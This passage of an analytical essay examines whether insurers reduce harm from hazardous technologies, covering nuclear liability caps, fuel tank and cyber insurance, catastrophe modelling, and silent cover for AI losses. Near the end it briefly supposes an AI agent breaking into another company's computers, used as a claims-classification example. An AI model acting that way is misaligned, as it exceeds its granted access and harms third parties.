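The insurers did not need to know which, because they had ways to set premiums despite the uncertainty. The liability pool charged cautiously and, after ten years, refunded any money set aside for claims that it had not used. (At 1980 interest rates, a dollar refunded ten years later was worth only 34 cents.) *Nuclear Property Insurance*, an actuarial paper from the early 1970s, describes a formula for how much weight the property pools should give their own short loss record when setting new rates. The weight was *P*/(*P* + $500m), where *P* was the premium earned over 20 years. With $100m of premium, the record would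 count for a sixth of the new rate and prior judgment for the rest.

A low limit also protected them. ANI has been profitable, but no accident has yet cost it more than a fraction of its present $500m limit. We therefore can't learn much from its results about whether anyone could correctly price the next $100bn of damage above that limit.

### The case against the cap

Critics regard the cap on liability as a hidden subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against harm above the cap. The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of an accident, which insurers struggled to estimate. If an accident did $100bn of damage, about $84bn would go unpaid. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, insuring that $84bn would cost at least $840,000 a year for each reactor, or about ten cents per megawatt-hour. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would cost ten times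 as much. In *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, Horst models how liability limits affect operators and the public, and finds errors in earlier estimates of what the limits are worth.

Most operators, like the chemical firm with $10bn in assets, are judgment-proof against an accident of this size, so abolishing the cap would not by itself get victims the missing $84bn. The Act makes more money available than most operators could raise alone. But it also protects the richest owners, who might otherwise lose more than their share of the scheme, and it removes any need to find further cover. Wood argued that where investors can spread a risk widely, extra cover costs society only its expected claims, and that the limit at the time was low enough for this to hold.

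Inflation strengthened his case. The $560m limit hadn't changed since 1957, and by 1981 it had lost more than two-thirds of its value. Reitze and Rowe (1987) called the scheme "only the illusion of coverage" and proposed that utilities build their own compensation fund if insurers would not offer enough coverage. A year later Congress raised the maximum retrospective premium from $5m to $63m per reactor, which increased total coverage from about $700m to about $7bn.

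The private policy has not kept up with inflation. Consumer prices have risen more than elevenfold since 1957, so the original $60m would be nearly $700m today, but the policy covers only $500m. The overall limit is about two and a half times its 1957 value after inflation, entirely because operators now promise to pay for one another's accidents. That limit falls by $166m whenever a reactor leaves the scheme.

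The claim that the insurance made plants safer is the hardest to test, because every American plant has had to satisfy the NRC, ANI and, since 1979, INPO, so there are no uninsured or unregulated plants to compare. The timing suggests that the regulator and the industry's own inspectors did more than the insurance to improve safety. Operators had carried compulsory insurance for more than twenty years when Three Mile Island melted down, and the largest changes in training, control rooms and inspection came after the accident, when the NRC rewrote its rules and the industry founded INPO.

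## When do insurers of hazardous technologies reduce harm?

Other hazardous industries offer better comparisons than nuclear power, because firms in them have had different kinds of cover or none at all.

### Can insurers do a regulator's job?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two American law professors, argued in 2012 that insurers can often regulate behaviour better than governments. In a condensed version of their paper for the Cato Institute, they point out that regulation takes information, and that government regulators have no general advantage in getting it and aren't paid for performance. An insurer, by contrast, loses money if it misjudges a plant's risk. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways liability insurers act as regulators. Besides setting prices and conditions, insurers do research, advise customers on preventing losses and deal with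 public regulators. American car insurers, for example, paid for crash tests and lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often lack the data or a strong enough incentive to reduce harm. If an insurer spends $5m finding out which valves fail, a rival that spent nothing can use the results, insure the same plants and charge less. Abraham and Schwarcz also think that most of what insurers do merely limits the carelessness that their own policies cause, and they don't count that as regulation.

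In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat (2023) argue that insurers as a group can profit from keeping risks high, since more danger means more demand for cover. Car insurers did not behave this way over airbags. An individual insurer also gains whenever its current customers make fewer claims before their policies end, whatever happens to the market in the long run.

### Trout's two-step test

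Trout's 2025 article proposes a test for which of these views holds in a particular industry. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and would gain if governments accepted his conclusions. He says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he finished the research before joining the company and that it did not pay for the work.

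Whether insurance makes a firm safer depends on how distorted the firm's incentives were before it was insured, and on how much of that distortion the insurer corrects after allowing for the moral hazard that the cover creates. Suppose a chemical firm ought to spend $10m a year on safety but spends only $6m because it is judgment-proof. Insurance at a flat price would make it more careless and reduce its spending to $3m. If the insurer's inspections and discounts then raise spending to $8m, insurance has made the firm safer. If they raise it only to $5m, the firm is more dangerous than it was without insurance, even though the inspections worked. Abraham and Schwarcz have this second kind of outcome in mind.

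If the uninsured firm had already been spending $10m, the insurer could at best have undone the harm its own policy caused. Trout therefore looks for industries where firms have strong reasons to spend too little on safety. One reason is being judgment-proof, and another is that a firm pays for all of its safety research while its rivals share the benefit. Managers may also ignore a kind of accident they have never seen. He expects these problems to be worst for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. By contrast, a company whose power tools injure customers will lose sales, so it has some reason to be careful even without a lawsuit or an insurer.

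Trout doesn't quantify any of this, and in practice nobody observes the $10m the firm ought to spend. Without numbers, researchers can use the test to explain almost any result after the fact. To use it properly, they need to know what similar firms did without insurance, or at least with a different kind.

### Boilers and fuel tanks

The oldest example is steam boiler insurance. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling cover in Connecticut in 1866, when boiler explosions were common. Its engineers inspected the boilers it insured, and much of the premium paid for these inspections. Many American states still accept an inspection by an insurer's qualified engineer in place of a state official's.

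Boiler explosions later became rare, but it is hard to know how much insurers contributed. Manufacturers also began using better steel, states adopted engineering codes, and the factory owners who bought policies may have kept better boilers to begin with. The example does show that insurers can organise technical inspections on a large scale when the equipment stays in one place and an engineer can examine it.

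Underground fuel tanks provide better evidence. Old steel tanks at filling stations rust, and the fuel can leak into drinking water. In 1988 federal rules began to require tank owners to have at least $1m of cover for each leak. Many stations were small businesses, and a serious leak could cost them more than all their future profits, so without the rules they would have been judgment-proof.

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to insure tank owners. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and a fuel tax paid for most of the rest. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

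Private insurers based premiums on the tank's construction and age. In 2004, one large insurer charged $185 a year for the cheapest new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost about $3,000 more than a basic one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, discounted at 5% a year. A past leak added 10–20% to the premium.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's switch:

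| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

The annual leak rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites in Michigan than in Illinois. Across some 26,000 sites, that is about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. Each clean-up costs $125,000 on average, so Yin and colleagues estimate the saving at about $400m.

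This estimate assumes that without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. But Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it may have had more room to improve as owners in all three states prepared for federal corrosion rules that took full effect in 1998. If we assume instead that Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. Private insurance would then have prevented about 2,000 leaks rather than 3,200, which is still a large effect.

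The study avoids the selection problem that weakens the flood surveys. The state funds were so cheap that nearly every owner used one where it was available, so careful owners were not choosing private insurance over a state fund. Filling stations also did not close faster in Michigan over the whole period. Some owners may have hidden leaks to avoid a higher premium, but they risked a penalty of $11,000 a day and could not easily sell a contaminated site.

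The funds had rules about the condition of tanks too, but rarely enforced them. A federal official told the researchers that refusing to pay for a careless owner's leak would have left the fuel in the ground. Private insurers often refused to cover tanks that didn't meet the new technical standards, or charged a lot to do so. In 1997, one insurer declined to cover a station with three bare steel tanks installed in 1975, and two others quoted $3,800 and $5,610 a year.

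Insurance priced by risk therefore worked better than insurance at a flat price. The study does not show that it worked better than no insurance, because the owners in Illinois and Indiana were also insured. In terms of the chemical firm, the study shows that an insurer can raise spending above $3m, but not that it can raise it above $6m. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) gives a theoretical reason to expect that it can. Fines do little to deter small firms that can escape them through bankruptcy, but those firms have to pay an insurance premium before any leak occurs.

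In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds against the cost of cleaning up their wells. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study, which Trout cites, found that about 6% of producers left the market at once, many of them small firms with poor environmental records, and that pollution outcomes improved. A bond differs from insurance because the issuer can recover any payout from the producer. Still, the result suggests that making judgment-proof firms pay in advance can reduce harm, partly by driving the worst of them out of business.

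### Pollution in China and oil spills in America

The evidence from Chinese pollution liability insurance is less favourable. China began testing this insurance in the late 2000s and in 2013 announced a compulsory pilot for some heavily polluting industries. Chen and colleagues (2022) found signs of moral hazard in the environmental performance of insured firms. Shi and colleagues (2023) studied pollution emissions, and Trout interprets their results as showing a weak improvement at best.

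The studies' results may differ because of who bought the insurance and why. A simple comparison will make insurance look harmful if officials press the dirtiest plants to buy it, and more useful than it is if they introduce it together with stricter inspections. Liability policies also mainly cover accidents, so insurers have little reason to care about a factory's routine emissions. Neither result is much evidence of whether insurance prevents explosions or large spills.

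Trout explains the mixed results by arguing that insurers do more about catastrophic pollution than about small, frequent releases. But his main evidence about catastrophic pollution includes the fuel tanks, whose leaks cost an average of $125,000 to clean up, and elsewhere he defines a catastrophe as an accident causing more than $100m of harm. The tanks are better evidence that insurers reduce moderate losses when they can price each customer's risk.

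Trout expects the worst moral hazard from national compensation funds such as the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. The fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. At the recent rate of nine cents a barrel, a cargo of a million barrels brings in $90,000, whatever the tanker's condition. The refinery or importer pays the tax, so the tanker's owner doesn't save anything by being careful.

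Trout's prediction rests on theory, and other rules besides the fund also affect a tanker owner's incentives. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the owner must pay for a spill first, up to a limit, and loses the protection of that limit if gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill. The same Act phased out single-hulled tankers. Large spills have become much less common since, but because the other rules changed at the same time, we can't infer from this how the tax affected behaviour. Trout accepts that a flat-rate fund can be reasonable if it comes with strict regulation.

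### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from attacks on computer systems, such as stolen data, ransom demands and lawsuits. Its history is more relevant to AI than that of boiler insurance because, as with AI, the technology changes quickly and an insurer cannot see from the outside whether a system is safe.

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand the market for cyber insurance. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, the government hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. It also hoped that insurers could revise their requirements every year, much faster than a government could write new rules. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it has done little to make companies more secure.

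Most insurers sent customers a long questionnaire instead of testing their systems. A common question is whether the company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company can honestly answer yes even if a few old accounts lack it, and an attacker may need only one of them. Insurers also learn little from the questionnaire about whether the company will keep its defences working for the rest of the year.

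Insurers learned so little from the questionnaire answers that most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, and gave little or no discount for better security. They would have learned more from thorough technical assessments, but companies dislike them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that insurers kept using questionnaires for fear of losing clients to competitors. Fuel tank insurers also competed for customers, but they could set a tank's premium from its age and materials without an intrusive inspection.

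Insurers also had trouble finding out which security measures worked, because their claims files often didn't record which defences a company had in place when an attacker got in. After a breach, an insurer typically supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. If the company is sued, American law lets it withhold some of what its lawyers collected, but anything written down outside that protection could help the other side win. So the lawyers sometimes don't want investigators to record or share what they find. Trout says that in some cases they have stopped investigators from sharing findings even with the company that was attacked, so its staff may not learn how to prevent the next breach.

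Insurers pay for liability, which is not the same as harm, so a lawyer who weakens a lawsuit can save them as much as an engineer who prevents a cyberattack. In a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, the average breached company spent $1.07m on legal costs and $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach. Other kinds of liability insurance have the same problem. Trout cites research by Shauhin Talesh, which found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims concentrated on teaching them how to avoid being sued.

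Cyber insurance may also encourage attacks. Avraham and Porat argue that when insurers pay ransoms, they fund more attacks, which increase demand for insurance. Kidnap insurance could have the same effect, but the small group of specialist insurers that dominates that market has worked to limit it. Cyber insurers have found it much harder to act together.

The best evidence in the insurers' favour is that many now require multi-factor authentication. An article in Tech Policy Press credits their nervousness about cyber risk with making it standard. Trout says that insurers have also agreed on requiring software that detects attacks on individual computers, and that some continuously scan their customers' systems or get security data from cloud providers.

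Insurers probably helped spread multi-factor authentication. After an unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, they doubled or tripled many premiums, and customers with fewer alternatives had to accept stricter conditions. But governments and software companies were also recommending multi-factor authentication at the time. Researchers could isolate the insurers' effect by comparing breaches at similar companies whose policies came up for renewal just before and just after insurers began requiring it.

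The new scans don't fully solve the verification problem either. A scan from outside can find an exposed server or outdated software, but it can't show whether every employee's account is protected or whether anyone responds to an alarm. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' controls. Trout's account of continuous scanning suggests that the second claim is too harsh, though the scans came late.

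Trout also cites cyber insurers' loss ratios, which measure claims as a share of premiums. The ratio was 32.4% in 2017, rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and has since returned to its earlier level. This shows that insurers can make money from cyber cover, but not that they have reduced attacks. If claims rise from $50m to $100m and premiums rise from $100m to $200m, the loss ratio stays at 50% although the harm has doubled. Trout acknowledges that a good overall ratio is weak evidence of how well insurers price individual companies. He adds that even a premium based on company size can discourage some risky business, though it doesn't reward care.

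### What the successful cases have in common

Insurers have done best where they could see the measures that reduced the risk. A filling station can document the age and material of its tanks, and the tanks change little for years apart from predictable ageing. Many car insurers now offer discounts to customers who let them record how they drive. Trout cites a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman in which drivers who accepted monitoring became 30% safer. These drivers were already safer than average, so those who refuse monitoring might not improve as much.

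Having a few large policyholders also helps. A $50,000 technical survey costs 1% of a $5m premium but ten times a $5,000 premium. People in the insurance industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100m receive far more attention than smaller ones. Insurers can also influence thousands of small customers if the information is cheap to collect, as it was for fuel tanks. Having large customers was not enough in cyber insurance, where even a long questionnaire could miss the one account that mattered.

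Specialist insurers and mutuals have a better record at reducing harm than general insurers. A specialist can afford to employ its own engineers, as the nuclear liability pool does. The members of a mutual share the savings when any of them becomes safer, and they often know the business well enough to recognise when another member is careless. Trout reports that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as effective regulators involve mutuals. Mutuals may succeed partly because of who joins them, since firms are more willing to share losses with others they already trust.

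Liability also has to be clear, or an insurer may save more by spending on lawyers than on safety engineers. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a firm by what is normal in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry then has good reason to bring the worst firms up to that standard, but less reason to raise the standard itself. Strict liability removes this problem because following industry custom is no defence. Trout's favourite example is workers' compensation, which makes employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. American states introduced it in the 1910s, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers' safety engineers probably contributed to the fall, but machines and working practices also changed a great deal over those years.

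Clear liability does little for safety if the harm appears too late. Workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s often fell ill decades later, when some of the responsible firms no longer existed. The firms' insurers eventually paid very large claims, but by then they could no longer charge a careless factory more or refuse it cover.

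## What data does it take to price a catastrophe?

The fuel tank insurers could base their prices on thousands of past leaks, but an insurer covering a catastrophe may have to quote a premium without any past losses to look at.

### The parts of a premium

Suppose an insurer sells a policy with a $100m limit to a plant that has a 1 in 250 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole limit. The expected loss is $400,000 a year. The insurer also needs capital, which is money it keeps available for a bad year. Its other policies will rarely have large claims in the same year, so it might hold $25m against this one instead of the full $100m. Investors may lose that money, so they might want 8% a year more than a safe investment pays, or $2m. If expenses take a fifth of the premium, the insurer must charge $3m to have $2.4m left for the expected loss and the investors. It will probably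 charge more if experts disagree about the 1 in 250.

| Part of the premium | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | $0.4m |
| Cost of capital | $2.0m |
| Expenses | $0.6m |
| Loading for ambiguity (54%, from the survey below) | $1.6m |
| Total | $4.6m |

Expected claims make up less than a tenth of the total, which makes it hard to work out a probability from a price. Denenberg's method for the nuclear policies treats all the money left after expenses as expected claims. Applied here, it would put the chance of this accident at about 1 in 42, even without the ambiguity loading.

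Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, asked underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price, to set premiums for imaginary risks. One was an underground chemical tank with a 1% chance of causing a $1m loss, so the expected loss was $10,000. The average answers correspond to these premiums:

| | Experts agree on the size of the loss | Estimates of the loss range widely |
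|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on the probability | $17,500 | $24,400 |
| Experts disagree about the probability | $27,000 | $32,300 |

The instructions told underwriters to leave out expenses and profit, yet they asked for $17,500 even when the experts agreed on everything. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that the underwriters were thinking about the insurer's other policies. An insurer may set a maximum chance of insolvency, and a new policy must then bring in enough premium to keep the company below that limit.

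Disagreement about a probability can justify a higher price. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 similar policies. If each has a 2% chance of a claim, the insurer can expect about 200 claims. If the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the expected number is still 200, but the actual number will be near either 100 or 300, so the insurer needs more capital.

That reason disappears if either every policy has a claim or none does, because then only the average probability matters. But *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992) reports a survey of actuaries in which ambiguity had its largest effect in this case. For a 1% risk, ambiguity raised the median premium about ninefold, compared with about twofold when losses were independent. This suggests that actuaries dislike ambiguity for its own sake, though only 14 to 22 of them answered each version. The underwriter survey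 was small too, with 32 answers about the tank, and nobody's money depended on the answers.

The loading can also compound as a policy passes from person to person. If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each add 25% for the same doubt, the premium nearly doubles. In interviews, reinsurers indicated they would usually still quote a price if experts disagreed about a probability. They were more likely to refuse at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact.

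### Thirty years without a loss

A loss record is little help with a rare event. If the yearly chance of a loss is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without one is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A 1-in-250-year event has a 0.4% chance of happening in any given year, so there is about an 89% chance that a 30-year record won't contain one. If the event happens once in those 30 years, an insurer relying on the record alone would estimate the yearly chance at 3.3%, about eight times too high.

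The same formula gives the highest probability consistent with a record of no losses. At 95% confidence, 30 years without a loss show only that the yearly chance of one is below about 10%. Chances of 9% and 0.04% both fit that record, although expected claims would be more than 200 times higher at 9%. To show that the chance is below 0.4%, an insurer would need about 750 years without a loss.

An insurer could get 750 exposure-years by watching 25 plants for 30 years, but only if the plants are alike and their accidents are independent. Watching 25 houses on the same floodplain for 30 years provides little more than 30 years of evidence about floods. Old records also become less relevant as builders change their materials and methods.

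Before the 1990s, some insurers just doubled their largest past loss, according to The Actuary's *Insights*. Hurricane Andrew discredited such methods in 1992. NAIC, the national association of American state insurance regulators, includes a primer on catastrophe models for regulators in its *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2025). According to the primer, modellers projected after the storm hit Florida that it could cost insurers as much as $13bn. Insurers who relied on past losses didn't believe the figure, but the final cost was $15.5bn.

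### Simulating the missing years

A catastrophe model replaces the missing loss record with simulated events, and modellers usually divide it into four modules. The hazard module lists possible floods or earthquakes, each with a yearly probability and a map of its severity. The exposure module lists the insured buildings, and the vulnerability module estimates the damage to each one. The financial module then applies the deductibles and limits to calculate what the insurer pays.

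Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 houses in a river town, each with a $5,000 deductible. Its catalogue contains four floods, with at most one in any year, though a real catalogue might contain tens of thousands. The last two columns of the table show what the insurer would pay if the town built a barrier that kept out the smaller floods, or if the owners flood-proofed every house and cut the damage by 40%.

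| Flood | Yearly chance | Houses flooded | Average damage per house | Insurer pays | With the barrier | With flood-proofed houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 200 | $25,000 | $4m | $0 | $2m |
| Medium | 2% | 500 | $45,000 | $20m | $0 | $11m |
| Large | 0.8% | 1,000 | $65,000 | $60m | $60m | $34m |
| Extreme | 0.2% | 1,500 | $105,000 | $150m | $150m | $87m |
| **Average yearly loss** | | | | $1.46m | $0.78m | $0.81m |
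| **1-in-100 loss** | | | | $60m | $60m | $34m |

The average yearly loss is the sum of each payment multiplied by its probability. The 1-in-100 loss is the amount that the insurer's losses have a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in a year. Here the large and extreme floods have a combined probability of 1%, so the 1-in-100 loss is $60m.

The barrier reduces the average loss by 47% and flood-proofing reduces it by 45%. But the barrier doesn't reduce losses from the worst floods, so the insurer needs as much capital as before. If the insurer holds a quarter of the 1-in-100 loss as capital, on the same terms as in the first example, the barrier lowers the total premium by only 26%, compared with 44% for flood-proofing. An insurer therefore has reason to offer a larger discount for measures that still work in a severe disaster.

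Insurers use real models in the same way. NCJUA-NCIUA modelled hurricane losses for a North Carolina property pool at the start of 2024. The modelled loss averaged about $420m a year, against premiums of $598m, and the 1-in-100 loss was about $6.9bn, or 11.6 times the premiums. In California, NAIC researchers found that rebuilding to a wildfire safety standard could cut the modelled average loss by up to 35% if every homeowner in the community did it.

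### What the models need to know

Floods and earthquakes require different information:

| Module | Floods | Earthquakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Rainfall, river flows, ground height and flood defences | Past earthquakes, the position and movement of faults, and soil type |
| Exposure | Exact location, height of the lowest floor, basement and rebuilding cost | Location, construction material, age, number of floors and rebuilding cost |
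| Vulnerability | Damage at each depth of water, from claims and engineering studies | Damage at each strength of shaking, from surveys, laboratory tests and engineering studies |
| Financial | Deductibles, limits and reinsurance | Deductibles, limits and reinsurance |

A postcode is too coarse for pricing flood insurance, because one end of a street may stand two metres above the other. When an insurer doesn't know a building's age or construction, the model fills in a typical value for the area. This may work well enough for a large group of houses but be badly wrong for one of them. Even when an insurer has some details of a building, it can miss others. For instance, an insurer could not tell from the Turkish pool's data on building age and height that a shopkeeper had removed a column.

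The simulated events also depend on a limited historical record. *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (2026) criticises the usual method, in which modellers copy and vary a few hundred historical events to produce tens of thousands. This fills gaps between known events but may leave out kinds of events that have never happened. Two models can give very different results for the same buildings, and some insurers combine several models.

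### How well the models have done

The Andrew estimate was only about 16% too low, but modellers already knew the storm's path when they made it. It therefore tested how well they could estimate the damage from a known storm, but not how well they could estimate how often such a storm would strike.

Earthquake models did badly in 2011. Japan's official hazard maps had not allowed for an earthquake as large as the magnitude 9.0 off Tōhoku that March. A month earlier, an earthquake on an unmapped fault had struck Christchurch, New Zealand. Much of the damage came from liquefaction, in which shaking makes wet soil behave like a liquid, and insurers' models had largely left it out. Later that year, floods in Thailand cost insurers more than $10bn, and few of them had a flood model for the country.

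Verisk's *About Catastrophe Models* gives a more favourable account. Verisk, which sells such models, says Hurricane Andrew in 1992 left at least 11 insurers insolvent, whereas $110bn of insured losses in 2011 bankrupted none, and it credits catastrophe modelling for the difference. But New Zealand's government had to rescue AMI, one of the country's largest home insurers, after the Canterbury earthquakes. Insurers elsewhere had also bought more reinsurance and spread their business more widely since 1992, though models probably helped them decide how much reinsurance they needed.

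One disaster rarely proves a model's probabilities wrong, because a 1-in-250-year flood can happen in any year. Checking that probability against experience would take centuries of data, which the insurer lacks. Vulnerability is easier to check, since one flood can provide thousands of damaged houses to compare with the predictions. But the Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) rates the uncertainty in the vulnerability module as high, because there have been few events and many things affect how well a building holds up.

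### Losses that come together

Even a weak link between the losses at different houses can make a bad year much worse. Take the earlier example of 10,000 houses with expected losses of $30m a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year falls from the average, is

*σ* · √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of houses, *σ* the standard deviation for one house (about $30,000) and *ρ* the correlation between any two of them. If losses are independent, *ρ* is zero and the standard deviation is about $3m. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to $30m. Adding more houses with the same correlation won't remove this risk.

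A further difficulty is that the largest losses may be so large that they dominate the average. For many kinds of catastrophe, losses roughly follow a power law. If *m* is the smallest loss in the data, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

(*m*/*x*)^*α*

The lower the tail index *α*, the more common very large losses are. When *α* is 1 or less, the average is infinite, so the average of past losses never settles down however long the record becomes. With a smallest loss of $1m, the insurer's average payment per loss depends on the limit as follows:

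| Limit | *α* = 2 | *α* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | $1.90m | $4.3m |
| $100m | $1.99m | $10.9m |
| $1bn | $2.00m | $24.1m |
| $10bn | $2.00m | $50.5m |

Raising the limit soon makes almost no difference to the expected payment if the index is 2, but if the index is 0.7, every tenfold increase in the limit more than doubles it. The price then depends heavily on losses that hardly anyone has seen.

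*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of the index from other studies, ranging from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and from 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents. Real losses are finite because the world's wealth is finite, so a modeller can cap them. But Chen and Wang warn that the results may then vary or mislead, and the table shows how much the choice of cap can matter. The index is also uncertain. One common method estimates it from roughly the largest 1–5% of losses, or 4 to 20 losses in a record of 400.

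Very heavy tails also undermine pooling. Suppose two insurers each cover one independent loss with an index of 0.7 and a minimum of $1m. Each has about a 4% chance of paying more than $100m. If they share both losses equally, that chance rises to about 5%, because either loss can now be large enough to cost both insurers more than $100m. With an index of 2, sharing would roughly halve the chance. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) proves more generally that spreading a portfolio across more losses with an infinite average raises the chance of an extreme total. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) finds that insurers gain nothing from sharing these losses but do gain from sharing losses with a finite average. A limit on each policy makes the average payout finite, so insurers can gain from pooling again, but somebody else must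 bear the losses above the limit.

### Insurers' record on new risks

Trout reviewed how insurers have priced terrorism, pandemics, cyberattacks and nuclear accidents. He concludes that they do reasonably well when they know a risk exists but are unsure how likely or costly it is, and fail badly on risks they never considered.

Terrorism shows how insurance pricing can fail. Before September 2001, American insurers typically included it in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5bn. Many then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply, and the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Such a large rise probably reflects uncertainty about the probability of an attack and a shortage of capital, as well as a new estimate of that probability. Specialist firms have since developed terrorism models, which underwriters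 regard as very uncertain but better than nothing.

But insurers could have listed terrorism as a risk before 2001. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events* calls their failure surprising, because al-Qaeda had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and another bomb had destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Insurers knew that terrorists attacked buildings, but they had not worked out what a much larger attack would cost.

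COVID-19 hurt business interruption insurers much more than life insurers. Life insurers model pandemics, and European rules require them to hold capital against one. They came through fairly well, though it helped that most of the people who died were past working age and often had little life cover. Insurers covering business interruption, which pays for income lost while a firm cannot operate, took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but some courts disagreed. Insurers that tried to exclude pandemics had at least considered the risk, so part of this failure was bad drafting.

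The cyber record is also less clear than Trout suggests. He treats 2017 as a success because cyber insurers' claims stayed low relative to premiums despite the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which cost insurers $60m and $3bn respectively. But much of NotPetya's cost fell on other kinds of insurance. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4bn under its property policies. A low loss ratio on cyber policies therefore doesn't show that insurers had correctly priced the risk of an attack like NotPetya.

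He attributes the jump in cyber claims in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when companies rushed staff into remote work and criminals exploited the confusion. That probably contributed, but ransomware claims were already rising in 2019, and the WannaCry ransomware attack happened in 2017. Insurers knew about this risk and still charged too little. They corrected their prices within a few years, which is easier when claims arrive every month than when a catastrophe comes once in a century.

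Insurers did better when they had estimated the cost of a specific scenario and knew which policies would pay for it. Life insurers had done this for pandemics, but property insurers had not done it for terrorism. The distinction between known and unknown risks is useful, but it doesn't explain these cases well.

Limits and exclusions make the record look better than it is, as Trout acknowledges for cyber and nuclear cover. In one 2023 model, a 1-in-250-year cyber catastrophe causes $30bn of insured losses in the United States, ten times what NotPetya cost insurers worldwide. Cyber insurers have not yet faced a loss of that size, and their policies would exclude or cap some of it. A long run of profits would not show that they had priced it correctly, because an insurer that charged nothing for a 1-in-250-year catastrophe would still have an 89% chance of going 30 years without one.

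## What AI losses will insurers cover today?

Insurers wrote most of the policies that now cover AI losses without thinking about AI. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she can safely mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her. The shop's general liability policy covers injuries to customers and doesn't mention AI, so the insurer will probably have to pay, although it never asked about the chatbot or charged for the risk. The industry calls this silent cover.

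### Silent cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the NotPetya cyberattack. After the attack, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, required its property insurers to either cover cyberattacks explicitly or exclude them.

AI losses are harder to sort because they can fall under several kinds of insurance policy. If a lawyer files a brief with citations that a chatbot invented, the claim looks like professional negligence. When staff at the engineering firm Arup sent £20m to criminals after a video call with AI-generated fakes of their colleagues, the loss looked like ordinary fraud. If an AI agent (a system that acts on its own) broke into another company's computers, the loss could involve cyber, product liability and professional liability policies at once. Many liability policies also exclude harm that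 someone "expected or intended", and insurers could argue that this exclusion applies.

The broker Aon says more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is silent, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, gives the same share in a study it wrote with researchers from the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Both Aon and AIUC can earn money when clients buy separate AI cover, and *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some people in the industry call AIUC's warnings overblown. Any such percentage is also partly a guess about how courts will interpret the wording of older policies.

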